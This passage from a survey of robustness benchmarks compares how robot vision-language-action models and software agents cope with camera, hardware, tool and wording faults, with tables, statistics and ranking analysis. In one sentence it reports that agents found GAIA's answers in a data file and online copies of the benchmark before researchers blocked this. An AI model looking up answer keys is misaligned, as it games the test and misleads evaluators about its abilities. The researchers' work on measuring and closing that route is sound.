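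Eight of the models ran on all four suites. Their pooled success rate fell from 93.2% in clean conditions to 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% at the five severity levels. The next table shows results at the middle level by fault.

| Fault | Middle setting | Pooled success |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera in a new position | 20° around the table, and nearer or farther | 45% |
| Scene camera twisted | 10° | 60% |
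| Robot base shifted | 5 cm and 10° | 69% |
| Commands rotated, as by wrong camera-to-arm calibration | 10° | 75% |
| Different camera lens | Field of view 8° wider or narrower | 78% |
| Different command rate | 50 per second instead of 20 | 79% |
| Table higher or lower | 4 cm | 85% |
| Gripper pads too large or too small | 15% | 85% |
| Wrist camera twisted and shifted | 4° and 1 cm | 89% |
| Movements too strong or too weak | 20% | 91% |
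| Errors in the reported hand pose | Typically 1 cm and 2° | 93% |

Models differ widely in how much of each fault they tolerate. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, still succeeds at least 80% of the time with the scene camera twisted by 15°. OpenVLA-OFT maintains that success rate up to 5° and X-VLA only up to 2°. OFT-Plus, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained further on LIBERO-Plus's perturbations, improves mainly on scene-camera faults.

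A wrist camera helps models cope when the scene camera moves, but they can fail when the wrist camera itself moves. Twisting it by 15° and shifting it by 3 cm, the strongest setting, cuts π0.5's success from 97% to 19%. NORA doesn't use a wrist camera, so this change doesn't affect it, but its success averages only 12% when the scene camera moves.

Enlarging the gripper pads caused an unusual failure in the task of putting a mug in the microwave. With the largest pads, the arm could still grasp the mug but dropped it on the way. No model succeeded in more than 2 of its 22 episodes with enlarged pads.

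At the middle severity, all eight models scored 5 to 18 points lower on LIBERO-10 than on the other suites. Part of this gap exists in clean conditions, because weaker models already fail more of LIBERO-10's long tasks. OpenVLA-OFT shows the effect of the faults more clearly, because its clean success rate is about 97% on LIBERO-10 and 96% on the other three suites. Under middle-severity faults, it still scored 7 points lower on LIBERO-10 than on the others. This is consistent with small errors compounding over many steps, although the different objects and movements in the long tasks could also contribute.

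### Slow commands and absolute positions

Running the arm at 5 commands per second instead of 20 cuts pooled success to 15%. At the normal rate, the arm completes only about 17% of a commanded movement before the next command arrives, so models learn to command much larger movements than needed. At 5 commands per second, the arm completes about 64% of the movement and overshoots. In one recorded sequence of eight commands, the hand travelled 17.4 cm instead of 4.8 cm.

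OpenVLA-OFT also carries out eight commands before it processes a new image. Eight commands take 0.4 seconds at the normal rate and 1.6 seconds at the slow one. Cui and colleagues changed the software around the model to separate the effect of less frequent images from that of having too little time. At the slow rate, the model retained 10% of its clean success with no change, 21% with four times as much time to finish, and 80% with a new image every 0.4 seconds. The corresponding figures for π0.5, which normally processes new images more often, were 50%, 80% and 89%.

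The choice of faults in LIBERO-RIG looks somewhat inconsistent. Cui and colleagues left command delay out of the score because engineers can fix it outside the model, but they kept slow commands, even though a similar fix recovers most of the loss they cause.

The form of a model's commands strongly affects its success when a calibration fault rotates them. OpenVLA-OFT outputs relative movements, such as 2 cm to the left, and its success rate falls to about 15% when the fault turns every movement by 25°. X-VLA outputs absolute hand positions, and its success rate averages 96.8% across all five severities of the fault, compared with 97.6% in clean conditions.

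An absolute position lets the controller keep correcting. Suppose that at each step the arm covers a share α of the remaining distance to its target, but in a direction that is off by an angle θ. The remaining distance is then multiplied by

√(1 − 2α cos θ + α²)

With α = 0.2 and θ = 25°, this factor is 0.82, compared with 0.80 without the fault. In both cases, a 10 cm gap shrinks to about 2 mm or less in 20 steps. By contrast, a fixed series of relative movements totaling 10 cm ends 4.3 cm from its target when the fault turns each movement by 25°. The model can correct that error only after it receives a new image.

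The result also depends on how LIBERO-RIG simulates the fault. It rotates the gap between the hand and the target, which has no effect once the gap is zero. If a real calibration error displaced the target itself, a controller could correct repeatedly and still bring the hand to the wrong place. X-VLA does badly on other faults, with average success around 30% when the scene camera moves or twists. Its training data also differs from that of the other models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of absolute positions.

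### An unexplained loss at the mildest settings

LIBERO-MOR covers more of the agent's loop than LIBERO-RIG, and Chen and colleagues report larger losses on it. The seven models they tested succeed in 79% to 97% of clean episodes and in 40% to 63% of all perturbed episodes. The last column shows where each model is weakest and what share of its clean success it keeps there.

| Model | Clean success | Perturbed success | Weakest injection point |
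|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | Camera images (58%) |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | Reported body state (52%) |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | Instruction (59%) |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | Reported body state (56%) |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | Reported body state (42%) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | Reported body state (45%) |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | Camera images (39%) |

Covering part of the camera image lowers success the most, to an average of 33% of the clean rate, while adding irrelevant objects to the table lowers it the least, to 78%.

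NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 succeeds in 95% of clean episodes, but each of the 22 perturbations lowers its success rate by at least 23 percentage points at the mildest setting. These drops are puzzling because some of the mildest settings should hardly matter. For example, the mildest image compression saves each picture as a JPEG at quality 90, which most people could not tell from the original.

| Perturbation of GR00T-N1.7 (clean success 95%) | Mild | Medium | Strong |
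|---|---|---|---|
| Light 10%, 40% or 75% brighter or dimmer | 62.0% | 66.5% | 61.0% |
| JPEG quality 90, 50 or 20 | 61.5% | 67.0% | 65.0% |
| Synonyms with a probability of 20%, 50% or 85% | 61.5% | 62.0% | 61.0% |
| Image 10%, 20% or 40% covered | 57.0% | 41.5% | 20.5% |
| One, three or five extra objects | 72.0% | 78.5% | 81.5% |

Changing the brightness by 10% appears to lower success by 33 points, while increasing the change to 75% lowers it by only one more. It is also odd that success is between 57% and 69% under 20 of the 22 mild perturbations, which affect everything from the wording to the friction of objects. Extra objects even appear to help, since π0.5's success rises from 75.5% with one extra object to 93% with five.

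Chen and colleagues treat these drops as fragility and do not explain why they are so large at the mildest settings. Part of the loss plausibly comes from the test setup. LIBERO-RIG uses the same trained version of OpenVLA-OFT, and twisting the scene camera by 5° there leaves success at 93%. In LIBERO-MOR, rotating the camera by at most 5° and moving it by at most 1 cm leaves success at 58.5%.

The time limit may cause part of the loss. LIBERO-MOR ends every episode after 220 steps, the limit that LIBERO-RIG uses for LIBERO-Spatial, where the arm has to move only one bowl. Many tasks in LIBERO-10 have two parts and take longer, so a disturbance that slows the arm a little could push them over the limit. LIBERO-10 makes up a quarter of the benchmark, and π0.5 loses 23 points under both mild brightness changes and mild image noise. But the time limit can't explain the whole loss, because π0.5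 reached 93% with five extra objects under what should be the same limit. Success rates for each suite would show whether the loss is concentrated in LIBERO-10.

The clean and perturbed runs may also have used different versions of the software. Some of the perturbed results for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 are labelled with the identifier of an older version of the benchmark's episode list. Chen and colleagues matched these results to the current list and kept them. GR00T's results don't have this problem, and they show the same pattern.

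Running the test at zero strength, for instance with a brightness change of 0%, would separate the effect of the setup from the effect of the perturbations. If GR00T still scored 95%, its sensitivity to a slight change in lighting would be real. If it scored about 65%, the setup would account for most of the loss, and 65% would be the proper baseline. GR00T's 53% under strong motion blur would then be 82% of its baseline score instead of 56%.

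Until someone runs this check, LIBERO-MOR's overall losses are weak evidence of how fragile the models are. The sharp drops between mild and strong settings are stronger evidence, because a constant loss from the setup would affect both settings. For example, covering more of GR00T's camera image lowers its success rate from 57% to 20.5%.

### Camera changes and errors in the reported pose

Moving the camera seriously harms performance in all three benchmarks. With the camera changed, OpenVLA-OFT averages 60% in LIBERO-Plus, 59% in LIBERO-RIG, and 44% in LIBERO-MOR, although the last figure may include the unexplained loss.

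Only LIBERO-Plus changes the arm's starting pose. The closest fault in LIBERO-RIG is a shifted base, which is the third most damaging fault at the middle severity. A model that has memorised which movement goes with which picture will fail when the camera moves, because it has to produce the same movement from a different picture. It will also fail when the arm starts elsewhere or its base shifts, because the movement has to change.

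The benchmarks give very different results for errors in the hand pose that the robot reports to the model. LIBERO-RIG finds almost no harm, with pooled success of 93.1% at the middle severity and 93.2% in clean conditions. LIBERO-MOR ranks the same kind of error as the second most damaging of its 22 perturbations. The figures below are for OpenVLA-OFT.

| Benchmark | Typical error in the reported pose | Success |
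|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-RIG | 1 cm and 2° | 97% |
| LIBERO-RIG | 5 cm and 8° | 95% |
| LIBERO-MOR | 1 cm and 5° | 52% |
| LIBERO-MOR | 3 cm and 10° | 24% |
| LIBERO-MOR | 5 cm and 15° | 11.5% |

Cui and colleagues checked why the errors had so little effect. At the start of an episode, the camera images are identical with and without the fault, so any change in the model's first movement must come from the wrong numbers. OpenVLA-OFT's first movement changed by only about 2% at the middle severity and 7% at the strongest. The model seems to locate the arm from the camera images. When the same errors enter the arm's controller instead, they move the arm to the wrong places. Success was 98% with errors of 5 mm, 89% with 1 cm, and the 47% described earlier with 2 cm.

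Some models can ignore the reported hand pose, but X-VLA needs it to choose absolute positions, and its success falls from 98% to 78% at the strongest setting. NORA and MolmoAct lose nothing because they don't receive the reported pose. So the pooled result doesn't show that errors in reported state are harmless in general.

LIBERO-MOR's larger rotation errors probably don't explain the disagreement, because OpenVLA-OFT still scored 97% on LIBERO-Spatial when Cui and colleagues completely corrupted its reported pose. LIBERO-MOR's own results are also hard to reconcile with each other. When Chen and colleagues replaced the entire reported state with zeros, π0.5 succeeded in 70.5% of episodes, about the same as under mild pose errors. With errors of 5 cm and 15°, it succeeded in only 31%. UniVLA, GR00T and CogACT show the same pattern. Wrong values that keep changing may disrupt these models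 more than zeros do. Or the errors may also reach the code that turns the model's output into movement, which would make the test resemble LIBERO-RIG's controller test.

Running NORA in LIBERO-MOR would help settle this. Any further loss as the errors grow would have to come through another part of the software.

### Instructions that leave out incidental details

Results on instructions conflict as well. In LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT largely ignores its instruction and loses only 16 points when the wording changes. In LIBERO-MOR, a single distracting clause cuts its success rate to 0.5%, though a model that ignores its instruction should not fail because of a few extra words. The difference may arise because Chen and colleagues tested a version trained on all four suites at once, which may depend more on the instruction to tell the tasks apart. The longer text may also have disrupted how the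 model processes its input, and Chen and colleagues suggest examining how it formats instructions.

People more often say too little than add distracting clauses. Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *VAGUEBENCH*, studied instructions that leave out details the agent doesn't need. For example, an instruction to heat bread with the microwave became "heat the bread". Their benchmark has 1,303 pairs of original and shortened instructions for household tasks in the AI2-THOR simulator. They kept a pair only if three reviewers independently agreed that both versions had the same goal and that the shorter one was still clear. The ambiguous instructions in LIBERO-MOR, by contrast, may leave out information that the robot needs.

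The six agents in VagueBench also differ from VLA models. They use general vision-language models to write a plan, and the simulator carries out its steps. Their average success rate fell from 40% to 32%, with individual agents losing 5 to 15 points. GPT-4o, the strongest, fell from 49% to 39.5%. Its share of empty plans rose from 10% to 19%, so part of the loss came from tasks it never started. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, and their loss may be smaller.

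Qu and colleagues also compared nine kinds of omission. Leaving out where an object comes from, such as "from the fridge", lowered scores by 14 points. Vague quantities lowered them by 24, and removing references to what the agent had seen earlier lowered them by 25. However, the percentages for these last two are consistent with samples of only 25 and 20 pairs, too few to rank them reliably. Some omissions may also remove information the agent needs. For example, "Put the cup back into the fridge" becomes "put the cup back", which is clear only to someone who knows where the cup was.

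The drop was larger in a small trial on a physical arm. Given the instruction "put the two earphones from red and blue cubes on the table", the arm succeeded in five of ten attempts. With the shorter "put the earphones on the table", it succeeded in one of ten, often because it picked the wrong objects. If the wording had no effect, ten attempts per instruction would still produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 14% of the time.

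## Software agents: screens, web pages and tools

When a software agent is working, a window may cover the button it needs, a page may fail to load, or a booking service may return an incomplete answer. Computer-use agents encounter these problems in screenshots, and tool-using agents encounter them in the text that a service returns. Tests of older computer-use agents have found large drops in performance. Results for tool-using agents conflict. In one benchmark, agents' success rate on customer-service tasks fell by about a third when tools were faulty, while in another, most models' scores barely fell.

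### Pop-ups, stray clicks and login screens

Sun and colleagues applied each of AgentHijack's nine corruptions to all 369 OSWorld tasks, which gave 3,321 perturbed tasks. They tested six general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three versions of UI-TARS, a model trained to operate graphical interfaces. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the nine.

| Corruption | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-72B-DPO | UI-TARS-7B-DPO | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
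|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2 | 22.4 | 16.2 | 8.1 |
| Pop-ups | 10.3 | 15.5 | 13.1 | 5.2 |
| Login demand | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Changed resolution | 11.7 | 14.3 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| Overlapping windows | 19.3 | 18.9 | 13.9 | 2.8 |
| Minimised window | 20.8 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 2.8 |
| Lost network | 22.0 | 19.8 | 13.3 | 7.0 |
| Stray clicks | 22.5 | 14.4 | 14.0 | 4.6 |
| Subtitles on the screen | 22.8 | 19.3 | 15.6 | 6.3 |
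| Marks on the screen | 23.3 | 20.4 | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| **Mean of the nine corruptions** | **18.1** | **16.4** | **12.8** | **5.6** |

The "average" column that Sun and colleagues publish includes the clean score, so it puts UI-TARS-1.5-7B at 18.7% instead of 18.1%.

UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best model in clean conditions, keeps 75% of its clean success on average across nine corruptions. Most of the loss comes from pop-ups, a login demand and a changed resolution, each of which cuts its success by more than half. Under the other six corruptions, it keeps between 80% and 96%. Losing the network lowers its success by only 2 points, perhaps because many OSWorld tasks need only the programs and files on the computer itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, loses almost nothing to the login demand but about two thirds of its success when windows overlap or are minimised.

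Small differences in this table mean little. If the tasks are independent, a success rate of 24% on 369 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about ±4 points, so the marks and subtitles may not have harmed UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The general-purpose models are even harder to judge because they rarely succeed. With pop-ups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate falls from 4.2% to 1.4%, or from about 15 tasks to about 5.

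To find out what goes wrong, Sun and colleagues examined runs of UI-TARS-1.5-7B and found three patterns:

- **Misplaced clicks.** The agent clicked on pop-ups even when the button it needed was fully visible. After a change of resolution, its clicks landed beside their targets, and with several programs open it sometimes worked in the wrong window.
- **Confusion about outside events.** In one run, a stray click opened a menu while the agent was creating a file, and the agent turned its attention to the menu. In another, a window disappeared and the agent attributed this to its own last action.
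- **Failure to notice a broken environment.** The agent kept trying to complete tasks without a network connection, or at a login screen whose password it did not have.

Sun and colleagues give these patterns as examples and don't count how often each occurs. The last two resemble the omissions in ASIWorld that triggered no error message. The screen doesn't show that somebody else moved the mouse, so the agent has to infer this by comparing the new screenshot with the expected result of its own action.

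A tight step limit may account for part of the losses. Sun and colleagues give the limit as 15 steps in one passage and 10 in another. With a limit of 10, closing one pop-up uses a tenth of the agent's steps, so an agent that needs all ten for the clean task would fail even if it handled the pop-up perfectly. Repeating the test with a higher limit would distinguish agents that get lost from agents that run out of steps.

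Success gradually declined as Sun and colleagues made the perturbations more severe by adding more stray clicks or marks, minimising more windows, or changing the resolution more.

Newer models have since outscored all nine models tested in AgentHijack on the clean version of OSWorld, so its results are weak evidence about current computer-use agents. A stronger agent might recognise a pop-up as irrelevant and close it, but it also completes more clean tasks, so a perturbation has more successes it could turn into failures. Only a new run of the benchmark could show which effect is larger.

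### Faults in web traffic

Web benchmarks usually run copies of websites in containers, which are isolated software packages that the researchers control. The pages load promptly and stay the same from run to run, so the clean condition has fewer disruptions than most of the web.

*WAREX* (2025) lets researchers add web faults to such a benchmark without changing the code of the agent or the benchmark. The software intercepts and modifies the network traffic between them. It can imitate common web failures, vary the content of a page, or insert adversarial attacks. Because it works on the traffic, it can add the same faults to any benchmark that runs in a browser. AgentHijack, by contrast, applies its corruptions to OSWorld's virtual desktop. WAREX covers a narrower range of faults, since changes to network traffic can't imitate a stray click or a minimised window.

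*WAREX* also measures cost-effectiveness, which a success rate alone does not capture. An agent that reloads a broken page five times may still succeed, but it takes longer and uses more paid model calls.

### Noisy users and noisy tools

Wang and colleagues used AgentNoiseBench to test 25 model configurations, including some models with reasoning mode both on and off. They added noise to τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench with simulated customer-service conversations, and to VitaBench, which combines conversation with tool use. They also added tool noise to two sets of search questions whose answers require combining several facts. They used a quarter of the tasks from the two conversational benchmarks and 500 of the search questions, running each four times per condition. The success rates below are averages of their published scores across all 25 configurations.

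| Benchmark | Clean | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 64% | 56% | 42% |
| VitaBench | 41% | 33% | 32% |
| Search questions | 36% | not tested | 29% |

Wang and colleagues report an average loss of 20.8% of clean accuracy. Losses vary widely between models. On τ²-Bench, tool noise lowers GPT-4.1's score from 56% to 30% and that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 81% to 61%. User noise lowers the score of the reasoning version of Doubao-Seed-1.6 only from 63% to 61% on the same benchmark and leaves its VitaBench score unchanged at 31%.

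Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. A language model can often guess what a badly worded request means because it has seen so much human language, but that doesn't help it guess whether a flight still has seats. If the booking service returns something wrong, the agent has no other evidence. This fits the results on τ²-Bench, where tool noise does three times as much damage as user noise. On VitaBench, the two do almost equal damage, and a few models, including o3, score slightly lower with noisy users than with noisy tools. Wang and colleagues also note that the simulated user is hard to control, which may have made the user noise less effective.

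Among the types of user-side noise, contradictory instructions do the most harm, since no single reading satisfies them all, while ambiguous instructions do relatively little. Among tool faults, failed calls do the most harm, lowering the average score to 0.31. Truncated results and useless extra text do less.

For most models, noise in the middle of a run does more damage than noise near the start or end. This may be because agents are still cautious at the start and have few choices left at the end, while in the middle they commit to a plan and may build a false tool result into it. Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this in the models' entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about its next output. In clean runs, entropy fell as the agent worked out what to do. User noise raised it at the first step, and tool noise kept it high from the middle of the run onwards. They sampled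 only 50 runs and acknowledge that the pattern is correlational.

Their main τ²-Bench scores mostly contradict another of their conclusions, that reasoning models are less robust than others in most scenarios. They argue that these models treat noise as a meaningful clue and construct elaborate explanations for it. Seven models ran with reasoning both on and off. Under tool noise, five kept a larger share of their clean success with reasoning on, and the other two kept nearly the same share either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, kept 78% with reasoning and 68% without. Reasoning models may well invent explanations for noise in some runs, but that doesn't seem to make them less robust overall on τ²-Bench.

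ReliabilityBench is much smaller. Gupta tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on tasks such as scheduling, travel and customer support. Each model ran in two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion, which adds written reflection on earlier mistakes. The tool faults include time-outs, incomplete data, rate limits (refusals because of too many requests) and changed data formats.

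These faults appear to do little harm when nobody rewords the request. Five of the 160 runs without rewording failed, and half of the 160 seem to have included tool faults. Even if all five failures were in that half, 75 of its 80 runs, or 94%, would have succeeded. This calculation depends on how the runs were pooled, and the sample is small, but it suggests that an agent can cope when roughly one tool call in six goes wrong.

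### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University provide the strongest evidence that tool faults can be nearly harmless. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The oldest is Claude 3 Haiku, and the newer ones include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

One of their two benchmarks is GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. The other is the airline part of τ-bench, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the airline part's 50 tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26.

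They ran each task five times, setting the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. They then repeated the tasks with faults triggered in 20% of tool calls, with changed data formats and with reworded requests. For instance, a flight database might return "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", or wrap the answer in an extra layer of data. GPT-4o rewrote the requests the way people type, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

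Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives the retention scores, capped at 1. Under tool faults, 14 of the 15 models keep at least 95% of their clean success, and ten score 1.00. Under changed formats, all 15 keep at least 91%. Rewording lowers success much more, with models keeping between 66% and 100%, and 82% on average.

The next table compares three models on both benchmarks. The customer-service results come from three pages of the Princeton project's website: *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The GAIA row for GPT-5.5 matches the accuracy on Princeton's *Agent* page for that model. The GAIA rows for the other two models are inferred, as the only ones that fit the averages over both benchmarks in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

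| Model and benchmark | Clean success | Retention, tool faults | Retention, changed formats | Retention, rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2, GAIA | 33.2% | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | 12.9% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

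GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning is the exception on GAIA, where tool faults reduce its success by more than a third, though they do not reduce it on τ-bench. Claude 3 Haiku, the weakest model in the study, has perfect retention in three of its six results.

The τ-bench scores are much less precise than they look. Rabanser and colleagues describe five runs per task, but the published τ-bench scores for these three models fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, or 78 runs. GPT-5.5's 79.5% is then 62 successes, and its 0.92 under changed formats means a drop to 57. Claude 3 Haiku's 0.94 means a drop from 16 successes to 15. For GPT-5.5, the 95% margin on a difference between two such sets of runs is about ±8 points, even without generalizing beyond these 26 tasks. A score of 1.00 therefore doesn't rule out a loss of several points.

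Some models probably lost more on τ-bench. The tracker's averages imply that at least one model lost about a fifth of its success there under tool faults, and at least one lost about a quarter under changed formats. With so few tasks, chance may explain part of these losses.

The GAIA scores come from more tasks, but they were lower in what appears to be an earlier table, Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA*. That table covers 12 models and includes retention scores as low as 0.77 under tool faults and 0.67 under changed formats. Before the final version, the team discovered that agents could find GAIA's answers in a data file and in online copies of the benchmark, and blocked both routes. They also repaired the software around the models, which had caused every task with an Excel file to fail. These repairs may explain why the scores rose, although the two tables also cover different models.

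### When users type casually

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models cope with technical failures but have trouble with rewording. They suggest that the effect of rewording depends on how much freedom the task gives the agent. On τ-bench, an agent can call only a limited set of functions, so it often makes the same function call even if it slightly misreads the request. On GAIA, a slight misreading may lead to a different web search, which returns different pages and changes the rest of the run. This explanation fits all three models in the table, since each loses more to rewording on GAIA than on τ-bench.

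Flawed rewrites could also explain part of the loss. The prompt told GPT-4o to preserve all the information, but the only filter Rabanser and colleagues describe removes formatting errors and texts shorter than ten characters. GAIA answers must match the key, so a casual rewrite that drops a detail about the requested format could turn a success into a failure. Rewrites can also make a task easier. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published rewrite names France and Paris, which removes two steps of reasoning.

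If the losses are real, they matter more than most of the faults in other benchmarks, because people often type casually, and some may do so most of the time. The most accurate model on GAIA succeeds on 79% of the original questions and keeps 88% of that success when they are reworded, for a success rate of about 70%. If half of its users wrote in this casual style, the clean score would overstate its success by about 5 points.

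### Unreliable without any fault

Much of the unreliability in the Princeton study appears even without injected faults. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency on GAIA, which is measured by repeating the same tasks, is 0.60. Given its success rate of 62.8%, this implies that it succeeds twice in a row on at most about 53% of tasks. A user who needs the same job done correctly both times would notice this 10-point gap sooner than the effect of tool faults, which did not measurably reduce GPT-5.5's performance.

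Agents usually took similar kinds of action across runs, but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and were sometimes less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, although their reliability improved more slowly than their accuracy. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years of model releases in the study.

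Models have become better at estimating how often they succeed, but not always at predicting which tasks they will fail. If one of GPT-5.5's τ-bench successes and one of its failures are picked at random, there is a 72% chance that the model was more confident about the success. For GPT-5.2 the figure is 57%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing, so its confidence would do little to help a user decide which bookings to check.

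Rule violations have fallen more clearly. A language model acting as judge found that Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its τ-bench runs, and GPT-5.5 in 6%. Across all models, the most common violation was a wrong amount in a charge or refund. The judge may have made mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one agent design per benchmark, so a different design could change any of these results.

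### Why some tests find little harm from tool faults

The Princeton results contradict a blanket claim that clean scores overstate reliability, because tool faults add almost nothing to the overstatement for most of the models. But AgentNoiseBench finds that tool noise lowers the average agent's success rate by about a third on τ²-Bench and by a fifth or more on the other tasks.

Newer models can't be the main reason for the difference. In the Princeton study, even models from 2024 have high retention under tool faults, while GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, loses a quarter of its τ²-Bench success in AgentNoiseBench. Both studies also tested GPT-5.2 with reasoning, which kept at least 95% of its success on GAIA under Princeton's faults but only 76% on AgentNoiseBench's search questions.

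The tasks explain some of the variation, as the two very different results for GPT-5.2 without reasoning show. But both studies include simulated customer service and questions that require looking things up, and on both kinds of task, tool noise hurts performance more in AgentNoiseBench. The studies disagree mostly about tools, and roughly agree about the effect of changes to the user's side of the conversation. GPT-5.2 keeps 87% of its τ-bench success when Rabanser and colleagues reword the requests, and 89% of its τ²-Bench success under Wang and colleagues' user noise, though with reasoning on.

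The faults themselves are the most likely cause, because Princeton's are much milder than a rate of 20% suggests. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues publish, a triggered fault doesn't go straight to the agent. The surrounding software first retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent receives a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens with probability

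0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

If the code that produced the results works the same way, only about 2% of tool calls return a fault to the agent. The table shows how much this changes the chance that a task includes at least one fault, assuming faults occur independently.

| Tool calls in the task | If 20% of calls return a fault | If 2.1% of calls return a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 10% |
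| 10 | 89% | 19% |
| 20 | 99% | 35% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 65% |

At the lower rate, most short tasks contain no fault. This may also be why Rabanser and colleagues found no clear link between robustness and the difficulty of GAIA's questions. Harder questions take more steps, so frequent harmful faults should have hurt performance on them more.

The faults in Princeton's test are also easy to recognise. Time-outs, server errors, rate limits and lost connections make up 90% of them, and an agent can tell from any of these that something went wrong. Another 5% are empty or malformed responses. The last 5% are truncated responses, the only ones an agent could mistake for a complete answer. None of the faults contains a plausible but false fact. AgentNoiseBench does include wrong facts, along with misleading content, and its noise is tuned to hurt performance.

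Visibility can't be the whole explanation, though, because calls that fail openly are the most damaging type of tool noise in AgentNoiseBench. The setups also differ in whether retrying helps. In Princeton's setup, a new call to the same tool has about a 98% chance of working. Wang and colleagues' failures include unavailable tools and unreachable services, and retrying is useless if the service stays down. The agent could then succeed only by finding another way to do the task, and some tasks may not have one, even though they are required to remain solvable.

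A stricter definition of success may widen the gap further. Wang and colleagues define a criterion that a run meets only if its final result is correct and every step was valid. An agent that briefly accepted a false tool result and then corrected itself would fail. They describe their main scores only as average success rates, so it is unclear whether those scores use this criterion. Rabanser and colleagues judge success on τ-bench by the final state of the database, so a run that recovers still counts as a success.

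The two findings are compatible if brief, visible failures are nearly harmless but persistent or hidden ones are not. If a booking service occasionally times out and works again a second later, the clean score is probably a good forecast of the agent's reliability. It is a much poorer forecast if the service sometimes returns yesterday's prices without warning. An experiment could test this explanation by running GPT-5.2 on the same tasks in the same harness and separately varying how many faults reach the agent, whether a retry clears them, and whether they come with an error message.

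## How far model rankings change

Comparing clean and perturbed scores can show that success rates fall, that the order of the models changes, or both. If a fault halves every model's success rate, the order stays the same. A buyer could still pick a model by its clean rank, although its clean score would be double its success rate under the fault. Another fault might move one model from fourth place to first while barely changing the average score.

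### Counting the pairs that reverse

Kendall's tau measures how well two orderings agree by looking at the models two at a time. A pair keeps its order if the same model leads in both conditions, and reverses if the lead changes hands. If C pairs keep their order and D pairs reverse, then

τ = (C − D) / P, with P = n(n − 1) / 2

where n is the number of models and P the number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and, on average, 0 for unrelated ones. The values of tau below are new calculations from the benchmarks' published success rates, not figures from the papers.

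Model rankings change most in the success rates that Cui and colleagues report for LIBERO-RIG. The perturbed column averages success rates across all eleven hardware faults at all five severities.

| Model | Clean success | Clean rank | Perturbed success | Perturbed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 1 | 71.0% | 6 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.3% | 2 | 80.8% | 2 |
| OFT-Plus | 97.0% | 3 | 79.6% | 3 |
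| π0.5 | 96.9% | 4 | 84.6% | 1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6% | 5 | 76.1% | 4 |
| π0 | 91.9% | 6 | 75.2% | 5 |
| MolmoAct | 84.5% | 7 | 59.5% | 7 |
| NORA | 83.8% | 8 | 55.0% | 8 |

X-VLA drops behind five models, which reverses five pairs. π0.5 also overtakes Cosmos Policy and OFT-Plus, which reverses two more. The other 21 of the 28 pairs keep their order, so τ = (21 − 7) / 28 = 0.50.

Ties need a small correction. If T_0 pairs tie in clean conditions and T_c pairs tie under perturbation, the usual version is

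τ_b = (C − D) / √((P − T_0)(P − T_c))

In LIBERO-MOR, π0.5 ranks first and UniVLA last in both clean and perturbed conditions. Under perturbation, CogACT overtakes GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, which tie at 95% in clean conditions. Of the 21 model pairs, 18 keep the same order, two reverse, and one is tied in clean conditions, so Kendall's τ_b = 16 / √(20 × 21) = 0.78.

The next table extends the calculation to other benchmarks. The LIBERO-Plus row uses Fei and colleagues' overall scores for ten models. The AgentNoiseBench rows use only the τ²-Bench scores of the eleven models that Wang and colleagues ran with reasoning on, so that no model counts twice.

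| Test | Models | Pairs reversed | Tau | Reversed pairs over 2 points apart when clean | Points lost by choosing the clean leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-RIG, all faults | 8 | 7 of 28 | 0.50 | 1 | 13.6 |
| LIBERO-Plus, all faults | 10 | 8 of 45 | 0.64 | 4 | 1.7 |
| AgentNoiseBench, tool noise | 11 | 6 of 55 | 0.74 | 5 | 5 |
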